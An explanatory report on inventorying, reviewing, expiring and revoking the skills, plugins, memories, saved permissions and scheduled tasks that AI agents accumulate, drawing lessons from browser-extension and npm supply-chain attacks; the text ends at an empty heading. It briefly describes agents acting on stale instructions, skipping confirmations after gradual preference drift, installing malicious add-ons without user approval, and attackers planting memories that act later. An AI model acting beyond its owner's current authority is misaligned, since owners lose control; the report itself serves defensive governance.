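# Inventorying, reviewing, expiring and revoking an AI agent's skills, plugins, memories and standing instructions

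## What an agent accumulates, and what it means to revoke it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, that it uses to carry out tasks for its owner. An agent in long use accumulates things that persist between sessions, such as software the owner installed, notes the agent wrote for itself, standing instructions, approvals and scheduled jobs. This report calls any of these an item if it can affect what the agent later does. Managing items means knowing which ones exist, reviewing them, deciding how long each may stay, and revoking some of them. Revoking an item means deciding that it must no longer influence the agent and taking the steps needed to ensure that it doesn't. Those steps are the hard part, because an item removed from one place often remains active in another.

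Suppose a developer installs a coding agent in January. In February the developer asks it to remember to upload finished builds straight to the customers' download page without asking first, and schedules a task that does this every evening. The first run stops to ask about the upload command, and the developer selects "always allow". In May the developer pauses the task. In June the company decides that a person must sign off every release, so the developer tells the agent and deletes its February note. The following January, the developer switches the task back on without rereading it. That evening the software starts a new session, gives the model the task's February instructions and allows the upload because of the old approval.

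The story is fictional, but it follows how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes scheduled tasks in its coding agent, Claude Code. Each run starts a new session, the task's prompt has its own file, and approvals saved for the task carry over to later runs. Nobody attacked this agent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey, finds far more research on storing and retrieving such state than on removing or repairing it. It describes a similar case in which a user states a preference and later retracts it, but an agent that scores well on tests of preference-following still acts on it. Those tests reward the agent for remembering preferences and have no way to lower its score for remembering one that no longer applies.

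### The kinds of item

Skills, plugins and connectors are collectively called extensions. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it seems relevant to a task. A plugin is an installable bundle that may contain skills, connectors and code that runs automatically on certain events. A connector links the agent to an outside tool or service, commonly through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and usually has its own credentials.

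The remaining items mostly accumulate as the agent is used. A memory is a record that the agent or its software saved in one session and can retrieve in another. A standing instruction is text that the software loads in every session, such as a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A saved permission is an approval that the owner gave once and the software keeps applying. A scheduled task is a prompt that the software runs automatically at set times.

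The table uses Claude Code as an example and draws on Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, *How Claude remembers your project* and settings documentation.

| Item | Who writes it | Where Claude Code keeps it | When it reaches the model | Can it run code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A publisher, the owner or the agent | A folder with a SKILL.md file, on its own or inside a plugin | A short description in every session, the full text on use | Yes, if the agent runs its scripts |
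| Plugin | A publisher or a colleague | Usually a copy in a cache folder, with an entry in a settings file | Through the skills and connectors inside it | Yes, automatically |
| Connector | A service's operator or another developer | `~/.claude.json`, the project's `.mcp.json`, or a plugin | As tools the model can call | Yes; a local one is itself a program |
| Memory | The agent | A folder for each repository, on one machine | The index at session start, single notes on demand | No |
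| Standing instruction | The owner, a team or an organisation | CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md files | At session start, or when the agent works in a subfolder that has one | No |
| Saved permission | The owner, by choosing an option in a prompt | For shell commands, usually `.claude/settings.local.json` | It need not; the software checks it when the model calls a tool | No, but it lets commands run unasked |
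| Scheduled task | The owner, or the agent on request | A folder under `~/.claude/scheduled-tasks/`, or Anthropic's servers | As the prompt of a new session | Yes, through the session it starts |

Skills have the most careful definition in the research literature. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C tests whether the skill suits the situation and goal, π is the policy that chooses each action or calls another skill, T tests whether to stop, and R is the interface, which consists of the name, parameters and return values that an agent or program uses to call the skill. A tool is a single call with no suitability or stopping test of its own, a plan lapses after one task, and an ordinary memory records what happened without prescribing how to act. C matters most when revoking a skill, because it lets the skill start without anyone naming it.

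In Claude Code, the model makes that judgement using the skill's description, which is loaded at the start of the session. Anthropic gives the example of a plugin with two skills, which adds about 180 tokens (word fragments) to every session and about 4,200 more if both skills run. Someone who reads only the text loaded at the start will therefore miss nearly all of the text that could later direct the model.

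A plugin can act without going through the model. A hook is a handler that fires on an event, such as the start of a session or a successful edit, and can run a shell command or send the event's details to a web address. Claude Code has more than thirty such events. A plugin can also start monitors, which are background commands that run outside any sandbox until the session ends and pass each line of their output to the model. This lets a plugin give the model new text at any point in the session.

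Memories and standing instructions are plain text, and the model treats both as context that it tries to follow. Anthropic warns that when two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily, so adding "always ask before publishing" does not revoke an older "no need to ask" that is still stored somewhere else. An instruction can also remain in storage after the model stops seeing it. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever limit comes first, so a line past that limit isn't loaded but can return if someone shortens the text above it.

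Saved permissions are different because the software enforces them. Anthropic states that text in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file does not change what Claude Code allows. According to Anthropic, "don't ask again" is permanent for a shell command in a given project but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits. An approval can also cover more than the owner intended. In Anthropic's sample prompt, the agent asks to run `npm test`, and the option to stop asking covers `npm test *`, which is that command followed by anything.

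Scheduled tasks combine the other items. Anthropic launched its cloud version under the name "routines", and *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes each one as a prompt, a code repository and a set of connectors that the owner configures once. A routine then runs on a schedule or in response to an event, whether or not the owner's laptop is open, so an out-of-date one can run with nobody present.

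### Why a clean prompt does not make a clean agent

When an agent keeps state between tasks, its next action depends on both the prompt and everything in its store, so checking the prompt covers only part of what can affect it. Ding and colleagues point out that a clean prompt and authority for each tool call are enough to ensure good behavior only if the agent forgets everything between tasks. A stored preference can fill in the arguments of a tool call. A saved credential can keep opening an account after the owner meant it to lapse, and a summary from months ago can outrank fresh evidence because it matches the search better. An attacker can also plant a record in one ordinary session that takes effect long after that session has ended, and filtering the current prompt won't detect it.

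Harm can also build up without an attacker or any single bad step. Ding and colleagues describe a preference for fast checkout that gradually becomes permission to skip confirmation on purchases over many conversations, even though each turn looks harmless.

Claude Code's split between text and permissions gives some protection here, since a memory cannot grant the agent a right that the software withholds. It did not prevent the upload in the opening example, because the February instructions gave the model its only reason to attempt the upload and the saved approval skipped the prompt that would have stopped it. A reviewer looking at either item alone could reasonably have left it in place.

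Ding and colleagues argue that where state is both retained and consequential, leaving it ungoverned is a choice that needs defending. They take seriously the fair objection that most of this does not matter much, because a wrong preference is easy to overwrite and many agents serve one trusted person on one machine, where fine-grained controls are more trouble than they save. Their condition seems right, and it helps separate notes that need governing, such as those about when to publish, pay or delete, from notes that don't, such as the owner's preference for two-space indentation.

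### Six questions for any stored item

To make the sorting systematic, Ding and colleagues model a stored item as a record with eight fields, s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩. The value v is the content, and τ is a timestamp. The other six fields answer the six questions below. They find that most memory systems represent only v explicitly. The table applies the questions to the February note from the opening example and to an invented plugin that reformats each file the agent edits. The plugin was installed with the default settings from a registry (a catalogue of extensions, which Anthropic calls a marketplace).

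| Question | The February note | The formatting plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: what permits it to influence an action? | The owner's request in a chat; the file holds no grant that the owner could cancel | The owner's decision to install, which a settings file records |
| Scope: for which users, tasks, tools and times may it apply? | One repository on one machine, with no end date | Every project of that user, with no end date |
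| Mutability: who can change it, and how? | The owner or the agent, by editing a text file | The publisher, by releasing a new version |
| Provenance: where did it come from? | A type label and the time of the last write | A registry, a version number and perhaps an author's name |
| Recoverability: can its effects be undone? | Deleting the file stops later use; no list exists of the uploads it prompted | Uninstalling stops new runs; files it has reformatted stay that way |
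| Actionability: what sort of thing is it? | A preference, which the model weighs | Executable code |

These questions are related. Provenance is the evidence for an item's authority, and scope limits that authority. Actionability determines how strict the other answers need to be, because a wrong fact may do little harm, while a bad skill has consequences as soon as the agent runs it. By these measures, the plugin is more dangerous than the note but better documented. The note is classed as only a preference, which understates what it could do alongside a saved permission.

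Revocation is a question of authority. Under a rule Ding and colleagues call authority monotonicity, a record may influence an action only while a current, unrevoked authority covers it. That authority may narrow over time but may never silently widen again. Switching the old task back on in January broke this rule.

### Five operations that people confuse

Disabling an item switches it off but leaves it in place, ready for use. Pausing the task in May, for example, disabled it but left the February instructions unchanged. Disabling may not stop what is already running. Anthropic notes that if the owner disables a Claude Code plugin mid-session, monitors that have already started keep running until the session ends.

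Uninstalling an extension removes it from the list of installed software but can leave its files on disk. After an uninstall, Claude Code marks the plugin's cached folder as orphaned and deletes it about 14 days later, so that other sessions that had already loaded that version can keep working. This cleanup runs only while at least one plugin is installed, so the last plugin's files stay on disk until the owner installs another.

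Deleting erases a stored record, but related data can remain. Anthropic explains that when the owner deletes a scheduled task on the desktop, the folder with the task's prompt stays on disk and the sessions the task created go into an archive. Derived copies, which are summaries, search index entries, skills or any other records made from an item, are harder to find. Ding and colleagues observe that a fact the user asked to delete can persist in a summary computed before the deletion. Some memory systems give old records less and less weight, but this doesn't delete them, and the right query can still bring them back.

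Expiring an item ends its validity at a set time unless someone renews it. Recurring tasks that belong to a single Claude Code session expire seven days after creation. They fire once more and then delete themselves, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". For anything longer, the company points users to durable scheduled tasks, the kind in the opening example. When an item expires, anything derived from it may remain. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps the memory files, so a memory can outlast the conversation that would have shown where it came from.

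Revoking an item means ending its influence, wherever that comes from, and may take several of the other operations. In June the developer needed to delete the note, rewrite the task's prompt and remove the saved approval, but only deleted the note. Soft revocation, which marks a record as invalid but keeps it in the store, is a halfway measure that experiments have found unreliable. Even a complete revocation doesn't undo past effects, so the build that went out in January would remain on customers' machines.

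### The order of the work

The work begins with a list of what the agent has accumulated, because the developer could not have withdrawn the February rule without knowing that it had left traces in three places. A reviewer then asks the six questions about each item. An extension that passes review must stay unchanged, or the next update will replace what the reviewer read with something nobody has read. Items that nobody reviews again lapse on their expiry dates. Revocation removes items that fail review or become a problem later, and repair addresses what they did in the meantime. Repair comes last but needs preparation from the start, because an agent can trace a bad action back to the record behind it only if it stored the link when it acted.

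## What browser-extension and package-registry incidents show about removal

Browser makers and package registries have been withdrawing harmful software for much longer than agent vendors have. Browser makers can remotely disable an installed extension because the browser keeps contacting their servers, but package registries only serve downloads and cannot disable or remove copies that users already have.

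### How browser makers update and withdraw extensions

A browser extension, also called an add-on, is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking. Many extensions can read and change every page the user opens. People mostly install them from the browser maker's store, such as the Chrome Web Store or Microsoft's Edge Add-ons store.

After that, the browser updates each add-on automatically, usually without telling the user. According to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, Chrome checks for updates at startup and every few hours. WonderProxy's *Browser extensions update whenever they feel like it* gives the interval as five hours in Chrome's source code and 24 hours in Firefox. Chrome installs the new version only when the add-on is idle, so a constantly busy add-on can keep its old version until the browser restarts. Administrators of company machines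 can pin an add-on to one version, but ordinary users have no simple way to do so.

Withdrawing an add-on can mean delisting it from the store, which stops new installations but leaves existing ones running, or disabling it in browsers that already have it. According to Google's *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page*, Chrome automatically disables only add-ons that Google has marked as malware. If a developer unpublishes an add-on, or Google delists it for breaking store policy, Chrome shows a warning that the user can hide while keeping the add-on. Users see no warning while a developer still has time to fix a possible violation or appeal.

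Companies can choose a stricter rule. Google's *Set app and extension policies* describes a setting that disables any add-on no longer published in the store. It is off by default, and it exempts add-ons that the administrator has pinned or force-installed. A company that pins an add-on for safety therefore also prevents this setting from disabling it.

Store-based controls can also miss sideloaded add-ons, which are installed from outside a store. Microsoft (2025) announced that Edge would detect and revoke malicious sideloaded add-ons, and released the feature in February 2026.

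### Three add-ons that turned hostile

The Great Suspender, a browser extension with about two million users, put inactive tabs to sleep to save memory. McConnell, one of the few users who noticed what happened to it, recounts the incident in *Malware in open-source web extensions* (2021). The extension's creator handed the project to a new owner in June 2020, in an announcement that mentioned a purchase but did not name the new owner. In October the new owner published a version that loaded a script from a server disguised as a web-analytics service. That version did not match the public source code and had no list of changes, and a few users became suspicious the same month. Google forcibly removed the extension on 4 February 2021, four months after the hostile release.

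Microsoft acted before Google did. CNCF TAG Security's *The Great Suspender* (2021), a case summary from a cloud-software security group, cites a 23 November 2020 report that Edge was already flagging the add-on as malware. The owner then released a version without the suspicious code, but it kept the same permissions, so a later update could have brought the code back. Most installations never received that version and kept the hostile one until Google stepped in, so McConnell thinks the hostile release had turned off its own updates.

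Google's removal did reach those installations, but it also closed the tabs that the add-on had put to sleep, and users struggled to recover them. It could not undo the theft of any passwords or login cookies the script had already taken. McConnell feared such theft but could not confirm it, because the server sent a harmless script to anyone who requested the file directly.

The attack on Cyberhaven, a data-security company, was much shorter. On 24 December 2024 an employee followed a link in a phishing email to a genuine Google page and authorised an application that could publish to the company's store account. Cyberhaven (2024) reports that the employee had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection but saw no authentication prompt. The attacker then uploaded a copy of the company's add-on containing malicious code, and it passed the store's usual review.

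*Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) reports that malicious code in the company's extension became active at 01:32 UTC on 25 December. Cyberhaven's security team detected it at 23:54, about 22 hours later, and removed the package from the store within an hour. The code stayed active until 02:50 on 26 December, at least 1 hour 56 minutes after the removal. Cyberhaven notified affected customers at 10:09 that morning.

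The number of people affected is less certain. The security firm LayerX (2024) estimated that the add-on had over 400,000 users and presumed that all were affected. That figure is probably too high, because only browsers that updated during the 25 hours received the bad version, and Cyberhaven says that version reached a portion of its customers.

Automatic updates delivered both the malicious version and the clean one that replaced it. The clean update could not retrieve the Facebook cookies and access tokens that the malicious code had sent to the attacker, so Ting asked customers to change passwords and check their logs. Cyberhaven also published a way to see what had happened on a given machine. One entry in the extension's local storage meant that it had received the attacker's settings, and a second meant that data had probably left the machine. Chrome erases that storage when someone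 uninstalls an extension, so a user who removed it before checking would have destroyed the evidence.

The security company Koi Security gave the name ShadyPanda to a group that had been publishing browser add-ons for about seven years. SecurityWeek's *Chrome, Edge Extensions Caught Tracking Users, Creating Backdoors* describes five of the group's add-ons, some from 2018 or 2019, that behaved normally at first and earned Google's "Featured" and "Verified" labels. In mid-2024 an update made them contact a server every hour and run whatever code it supplied. Koi found them sending out records of the pages users visited.

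Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* counts 300,000 users across the five extensions, but SecurityWeek attributes that many to Clean Master alone. The rest of the 4.3 million had installed a separate set of five Edge add-ons from the same publisher, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).

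Koi's report came in December 2025, about a year and a half after the hostile update. According to Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware*, at least five add-ons with four million users were still collecting data on 1 December. Google then confirmed that none remained in its store, and Microsoft removed the ones in its store. Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked* still told readers to check their browsers, because delisting the add-ons had not uninstalled them.

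A careful review at installation would probably have passed all three. Pinning would have kept out the hostile updates, but it cannot control an add-on that fetches its code from a server while running. Google's newer add-on format, Manifest V3, bans remotely loaded code for that reason.

### How long dangerous add-ons stay listed

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) looked at less prominent cases. For 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023, removal came an average of 380 days after the last update. For 184 extensions with known security flaws, the vulnerable versions had stayed up for 1,248 days on average, and about half were still available and still vulnerable two years after researchers disclosed the flaws.

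Hsu and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, since an add-on may have been dangerous before its last update. The malware figure could also be too high, because an add-on that loads code from a server can become malicious long after its last update. In their most extreme case, Google removed TeleApp as malware in 2022, eight and a half years after its last update in 2013, but nobody has shown that it was harmful for that whole time.

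Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’* reports Google's response that less than 1 percent of extensions contain malware. This can be consistent with the study's result, because the odds of installing malware today can be low even if someone who does install it might wait 380 days for the store to act. User ratings were little help in spotting extensions with malware, which scored about as well as harmless ones.

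Removing one listing often leaves others with the same code in place. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot add-ons with an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations, one each in January, February and March 2023, though none of the three had changed in that time. The researchers infer that Google's reviewers were not searching for similar code.

A malicious add-on removed from one store can also remain available in another. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, matched add-ons that appeared in both the Chrome and Edge stores. They found 11 malicious ones, with almost 134,000 users, that stayed in Edge's store for an average of 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome versions as malware. One, a screen recorder, copied users' Facebook cookies to an outside server every two days and received two more updates on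 Edge after Google had removed the Chrome version. When the researchers reported seven add-ons to Microsoft in December 2025, the company confirmed and removed five within a day.

Delisting isn't always permanent. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 add-ons that returned to Chrome's store after removal and were labeled malware at some point. About 72 percent of removals from that store had no published reason, so an outsider often can't tell whether the developer retired an add-on or Google removed it. Anyone deciding whether to keep an installed copy needs to know which happened.

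Publishers who lose a listing may also create another. Microsoft tied 119 Edge add-ons with 2.6 million downloads to a single campaign, StegoAd, according to Malwarebytes. Security Affairs' *StegoAd* reports that the campaign's operators adapted within weeks of each wave of removals by changing their servers and encryption.

Stores can remove an extension before any harm is known. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) describes an extension with 1.6 million installations that contained code for collecting browsing history. Both companies delisted it even though the code was switched off and investigators found no evidence that data had left anyone's machine.

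### What package registries can withdraw

A package registry is a catalogue of reusable code. The largest are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. A program that uses one package usually also depends on dozens of others that the package itself uses. Developers choose few of these themselves. Their software selects compatible versions and downloads them automatically.

Registries have several ways to withdraw a package:

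- **Unpublishing** deletes a version from the registry. In March 2016 a developer unpublished left-pad, an npm package of 11 lines, and builds failed across the industry because so much other software depended on it. npm restored it within hours and then restricted unpublishing. An author can now do it freely only in the first 72 hours, and only if no other public package depends on theirs.
- **Yanking** hides a version from anyone making a fresh choice but keeps the file available. On PyPI, an installer skips a yanked version unless the project asks for exactly that one. Rust's registry, crates.io, works similarly. This avoids another left-pad, but a project that fixed its dependencies to a bad version will go on downloading it.
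- **Quarantine** is PyPI's measure for suspected malware. An administrator freezes the project so that nobody can install it and its owner cannot change it, and can lift the freeze if the suspicion proves wrong.
- **Security placeholders** are harmless packages that npm publishes under the name of a malicious one. They stop anyone else from registering the name, and a program that still asks for the package gets an empty one. A placeholder is a kind of tombstone, a small record that something was removed, kept so that it doesn't come back.

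All four change what the registry will supply in future, but none uninstalls anything, because the registry connects to a machine only when that machine requests a download. Package managers keep a local cache of earlier downloads, and many companies run a mirror, a private copy of the registry that can keep serving a deleted version. Developers also build packages into finished programs, which contain the code and don't contact the registry again.

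### Three compromised packages

The 2018 attack on event-stream, an npm package with around two million downloads a week, got into a finished program through a dependency. The package's author, Dominic Tarr, had lost interest in it and gave publishing rights to a volunteer who offered to help. On 9 September the volunteer released a version that depended on a new package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. A week later the volunteer released a new major version without that dependency, so anyone checking the latest release would have found nothing wrong. The malicious code arrived on 5 October in an update to flatmap-stream, and programs that used the older version of event-stream picked it up automatically.

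The code acted only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal the keys to large accounts. A developer reported it publicly on 20 November after looking into an odd warning message, and npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious update. By then several releases of Copay contained the code. Deleting the package did not protect people who had those releases on their phones. They had to install a new version of the wallet and move their money to new keys.

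A worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the machine for passwords and access tokens and posted them in a public GitHub repository. If it found a token for publishing to npm, it also released infected versions of the developer's own packages. Researchers noticed the worm within about a day. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

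Removing the packages did not cancel the stolen tokens. Each owner had to do that separately, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told developers to replace all their credentials. A reworked version of the worm infected hundreds more packages that November.

The attack on axios in March 2026 lasted only hours. Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, with roughly 100 million downloads a week. Attackers tricked its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, into installing malware, then used his account to publish two versions that depended on a malicious package called plain-crypto-js. Saayman's account and the security firm StepSecurity's analysis give the following timeline.

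| Time (UTC) | Hours from first bad axios release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | 18.4 before | The attackers publish a harmless version of plain-crypto-js, so that the package has a history |
| 30 March, 23:59 | 0.4 before | They publish the malicious version |
| 31 March, 00:21 | 0 | They publish the first bad version of axios |
| 31 March, about 01:00 | 0.7 | They publish a second one, for users of an older release line |
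| 31 March, 01:38 | 1.3 | Another maintainer, without the power to remove the versions, alerts npm |
| 31 March, 03:15 | 2.9 | npm removes both versions of axios |
| 31 March, 03:29 | 3.1 | npm removes plain-crypto-js, and later puts a placeholder under its name |

This response was fast, but still too slow to protect everyone. Huntress, a security company, saw the first infection among its customers 89 seconds after publication. The package's install script downloaded a program that gave the attackers remote control of the machine. The script then deleted itself and replaced the package's description file with a clean one carrying the earlier, harmless version number. A developer who later listed the installed packages would have seen the wrong version, and deleting the package would have left the remote-control program running.

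### Waiting before adopting a new version

One defence, which developers call a cooldown, is to refuse any package version until it has been public for some days. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, added a setting for this in September 2025, and other tools have similar ones. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten attacks on software packages and found that eight were stopped in less than a week. A seven-day wait would have protected users from those eight with almost no downside.

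A seven-day wait would also have been enough for axios and for Cyberhaven's add-on. It would not have helped with event-stream, where the compromise took 46 days to discover, or with The Great Suspender, where users noticed quickly but the store took four months to act. ShadyPanda's hostile update went unreported for about a year and a half. Waiting works when an attack is easy to notice and someone is looking for it, but does little against a patient publisher.

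Some developers object that if everyone waits, nobody will discover the bad version. Woodruff replies that security companies scanning new packages as they appear, rather than victims, find most of these attacks. That seems right for npm and PyPI, where several companies compete to report malware first. The argument is weaker for a small registry that nobody scans.

A more serious drawback of waiting periods is that they delay security fixes. In December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used web framework, released a fix for a flaw that let attackers run code on other people's servers. Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaw within hours. A company that waited seven days before installing any update, without exceptions, would have left its servers open to attack for a week.

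Waiting periods for updates usually exempt security fixes. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, delays routine updates but not those that fix a flaw listed in GitHub's advisory database, so an attacker can't skip the wait by describing a malicious release as urgent. However, if a developer releases a fix quietly and nobody writes an advisory, the fix waits like any routine update. A machine that already has a malicious version also needs an exemption, because it should move immediately to a clean version, which can be an older one that somebody has reviewed.

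For most packages, waiting about a week, with these exceptions, looks worthwhile. The case for waiting is weaker for software exposed to the open internet, where an unpatched flaw may be the larger danger.

### What carries over to agents

Much of this applies to an agent's plugins and connectors, which have publishers, versions and registries. One difference is that the agent may install them itself. Microsoft investigated malicious add-ons, with about 900,000 reported installations, that imitated AI assistants and collected people's chats with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In some cases, browsers with built-in agents downloaded these add-ons without asking the user for explicit approval. Microsoft attributes this to the add-ons' convincing names and descriptions.

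Users of the same add-ons could switch off data collection, but later updates switched it back on. Under Ding and colleagues' rule that authority may never silently widen again, the updates should have left it off.

Other items are less like packaged software. The table shows where the older methods work for an agent and where they don't.

| Lesson from browsers and registries | Where it carries over | Where it does not |
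|---|---|---|
| Delisting stops new installations and leaves old ones running | Plugins, skills and connectors from a registry | A memory was never listed anywhere, so there is nothing to delist |
| The maker can disable an installed copy remotely | Extensions that the agent's software checks against a central list | Skills copied by hand, and notes that the agent wrote for itself |
| One report can protect everybody who has the same code | Scripts and packaged code, which software can match by hash or similarity | Instructions in plain language: a reworded copy can have the same effect, and the same sentence can be harmless for one agent and dangerous for another |
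| A publisher can send out a fix, and a known bad publisher is a warning sign | Extensions with an identifiable publisher | Memories with no publisher: nobody issues an advisory or a corrected version, and the owner may have the only copy |
| A waiting period lets others find the problem first | New versions of widely used extensions | A memory or private instruction, which nobody else is testing |
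| A placeholder stops a removed name from coming back | Blocking a particular extension by name | Agents that install things themselves: one that still has the same task may find a substitute under another name, or write its own |
| Removal does not recover stolen data or cancel stolen credentials | Every item that could read private data or use an account | No exception: an agent may also have copied what it read into its own memories |

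## Making the inventory

No registry lists the memories an agent has saved or the skills it has written, and download records don't show what is still installed, so the agent's owner has to make the inventory. This means finding every place where items can be stored, reading each place with a script and comparing the results with what somebody approved.

### Where to look

The locations below are for Claude Code and come mostly from Anthropic's *Explore the .claude directory* and *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces*. Other agents have similar locations under other names.

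- **Settings.** A user can install a plugin for all their own projects, for themselves in one project, or for everyone who works on a project. Administrators can also install plugins that users cannot change. Each choice has its own settings file, and a scan has to read them all.
- **Plugin cache.** The settings show which plugins are switched on, while the cache shows whose files are on the machine, including those of recently uninstalled plugins.
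- **Memory stores.** Besides the main agent's folder for each repository, there may be one called `agent-memory`. It holds the memories of subagents, which are helpers that the main agent gives parts of a task.
- **Instruction files.** These can be in the user's home folder, the top folder of a project or any subfolder. Claude Code can read an AGENTS.md file in place of CLAUDE.md, so a script should search for both names.
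- **Connector credentials.** Some are in files on the machine. The outside service may also have a list of applications that can use the account, and that list can include connectors the owner deleted locally.
- **Schedules.** A scan of laptops alone will miss the scheduled tasks on Anthropic's servers.

A user can move Claude Code's whole configuration folder by changing one environment variable. A script that checks only the default location would then find nothing, or a copy that is no longer used.

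Asking the agent what it has stored is quicker but unreliable, because the model sees only part of it. The model doesn't normally see the code of a plugin's hooks, for example, or anything past the size limit of its memory index. A script can read the files directly, as some open-source scanners already do. One of them, *agent-bom*, lists agents, connectors and skills and maps what each could reach. According to its documentation, a path on the map does not prove that anything ran.

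The scan should run at least monthly, because Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default. A company that takes inventory quarterly will often find a memory after the transcript that explains it has been deleted.

The next step is to compare what the scan found with the list of approved items. An unapproved item that the scan found may be something nobody chose, since Claude Code automatically installs any plugins that another plugin needs. An approved item that the scan didn't find may be gone or somewhere the script didn't look. One way to test the script is to put a harmless dummy item in every location and check that the scan finds them all.

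### The record for each item

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, recommends an internal registry that lists each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and evaluation status. Those five fields are a good start for skills that a company writes and approves itself. Withdrawing an item and repairing any damage it caused requires six more fields. The table leaves out the item's name and location, which the record should already include.

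| Field | What to record | Later step that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The job the item is for | Review: shows whether the item does more than its job requires |
| Owner | A team and a named person | Expiry: somebody has to decide whether to renew the item |
| Version | The exact version, or the date of the last edit | Revocation: finds every machine with a bad release |
| Dependencies | Other items, packages, services and web pages it uses | Revocation: shows what else to remove and what will stop working |
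| Evaluation status | Date and result of the last check | Review: shows which items are due for another look |
| Content hash | A short code computed from the contents, which changes if they do | Keeping an approved item unchanged: reveals an edit that left the version number alone |
| Source | The registry, person, web page or conversation it came from | Revocation: finds other items from the same source |
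| Permissions | Files, accounts and commands it can use | Revocation: lists the credentials to cancel |
| Date of last use | When it last affected a task | Expiry: identifies items that nobody would miss |
| Expiry date | When it lapses unless the owner renews it | Expiry: lets software switch it off without a meeting |
| Derived copies | Summaries, skills and other records made from it | Repair: shows where its content may survive |

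A version number is weak evidence of what is installed because a malicious package can change it, as the one in the axios attack did. A hash taken at download, before any script runs, would not have that weakness.

Remote connectors are harder to hash because their code runs on someone else's server. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs to know which connector is installed and what authority it presents to the agent. The model chooses tools partly by the names, descriptions and parameters the server sends, and the server's operator can change these without touching the user's machine. A practical answer is to save and hash that text.

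The date of last use is the hardest field to fill in. Anthropic offers no usage statistics through its interface for uploading skills to the Claude API, and tells companies to log which skills each request includes. Inclusion only means that the model could have used the skill. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a record for each run that separates the skills that were installed, shown to the model, activated and excluded. A skill shown in 500 sessions and never activated would be an easy choice for removal. Memories would need a different kind of record, because Claude Code loads the memory index in every session whether or not any line of it is relevant.

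Some fields will have no answer. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has a useful rule that software lists should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. In an agent's inventory, a high-risk item whose source is "unknown" should be reviewed first.

*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a longer record, adding the stage each skill has reached, from raw experience to archived, its links to other skills and its success rate. The system turned 99 of 125 documents, scripts and other sources into skill records. The researchers followed one skill through every stage but have not tested the system on tens of thousands of skills. For most companies the shorter record seems the better choice, since a field that nobody keeps up to date can mislead a reviewer.

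### What inventories miss

**Items inside plugins** are easy to overlook because agents display them differently. According to *@skills* (2026), Claude Code's desktop application lists plugins with a count of the skills inside each, while OpenAI's Codex shows plugins and skills in parallel lists. Someone who copies the names from the Claude Code screen would record a plugin with six skills as one item. The scan should open each plugin and record every item inside it separately, with a link to the plugin.

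**Instructions from the web** can change without any change to the item that uses them. A skill might tell the agent to read a web page before each task and follow the procedure there. Editing the page would not change the skill's hash, much as ShadyPanda's add-ons could run new code without an update. The record should list such pages as dependencies. Saving a copy of each page helps, but a server can send the agent something different from what it sends a reviewer, as the server behind The Great Suspender did.

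**Skills the agent wrote** have no publisher and usually no approval. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on skill collections that change over time, 103 of them from 2026, and lists ten kinds of change, including merging, splitting and rewriting skills. When two skills have been merged, revoking either original should prompt a review of the merged skill. Li also found that researchers use "skill" to mean at least six things, among them program code, written lessons and small sets of extra model weights. A scan for files named SKILL.md would find only some of these, and nobody can review weights by reading them. The most reliable way to catch changes is for the agent's software to log each one as it happens.

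**Copies in other places** accumulate because many agents read skills from their own folder. A developer who uses both Claude Code and the Windsurf editor may have the same skill in `.claude/skills` and `.windsurf/skills`. Anthropic advises companies to keep the master copy in a version-control system and set up their own process for syncing other copies with it. Comparing hashes will find identical copies but miss reworded ones.

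**Orphaned items** are items that nobody is currently responsible for, usually because the owner has left or changed jobs. (Anthropic uses "orphaned" more narrowly, for the cached files of an uninstalled plugin.) Many of a departing employee's items disappear when the company wipes their laptop and closes their accounts. The ones that remain are those other people rely on, such as a skill in a shared repository or a connector that uses a team account.

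Comparing the owner field with the staff directory each month will find most orphans. Listing only a team as owner keeps the field valid when someone leaves, but renewal requests may then go to a mailbox that nobody reads, so the table includes a person as well. If no one takes over an orphaned item within, say, two weeks, the company should disable it, starting with anything that has credentials. A new owner should review the item before accepting it.

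### Bills of materials for AI and agents

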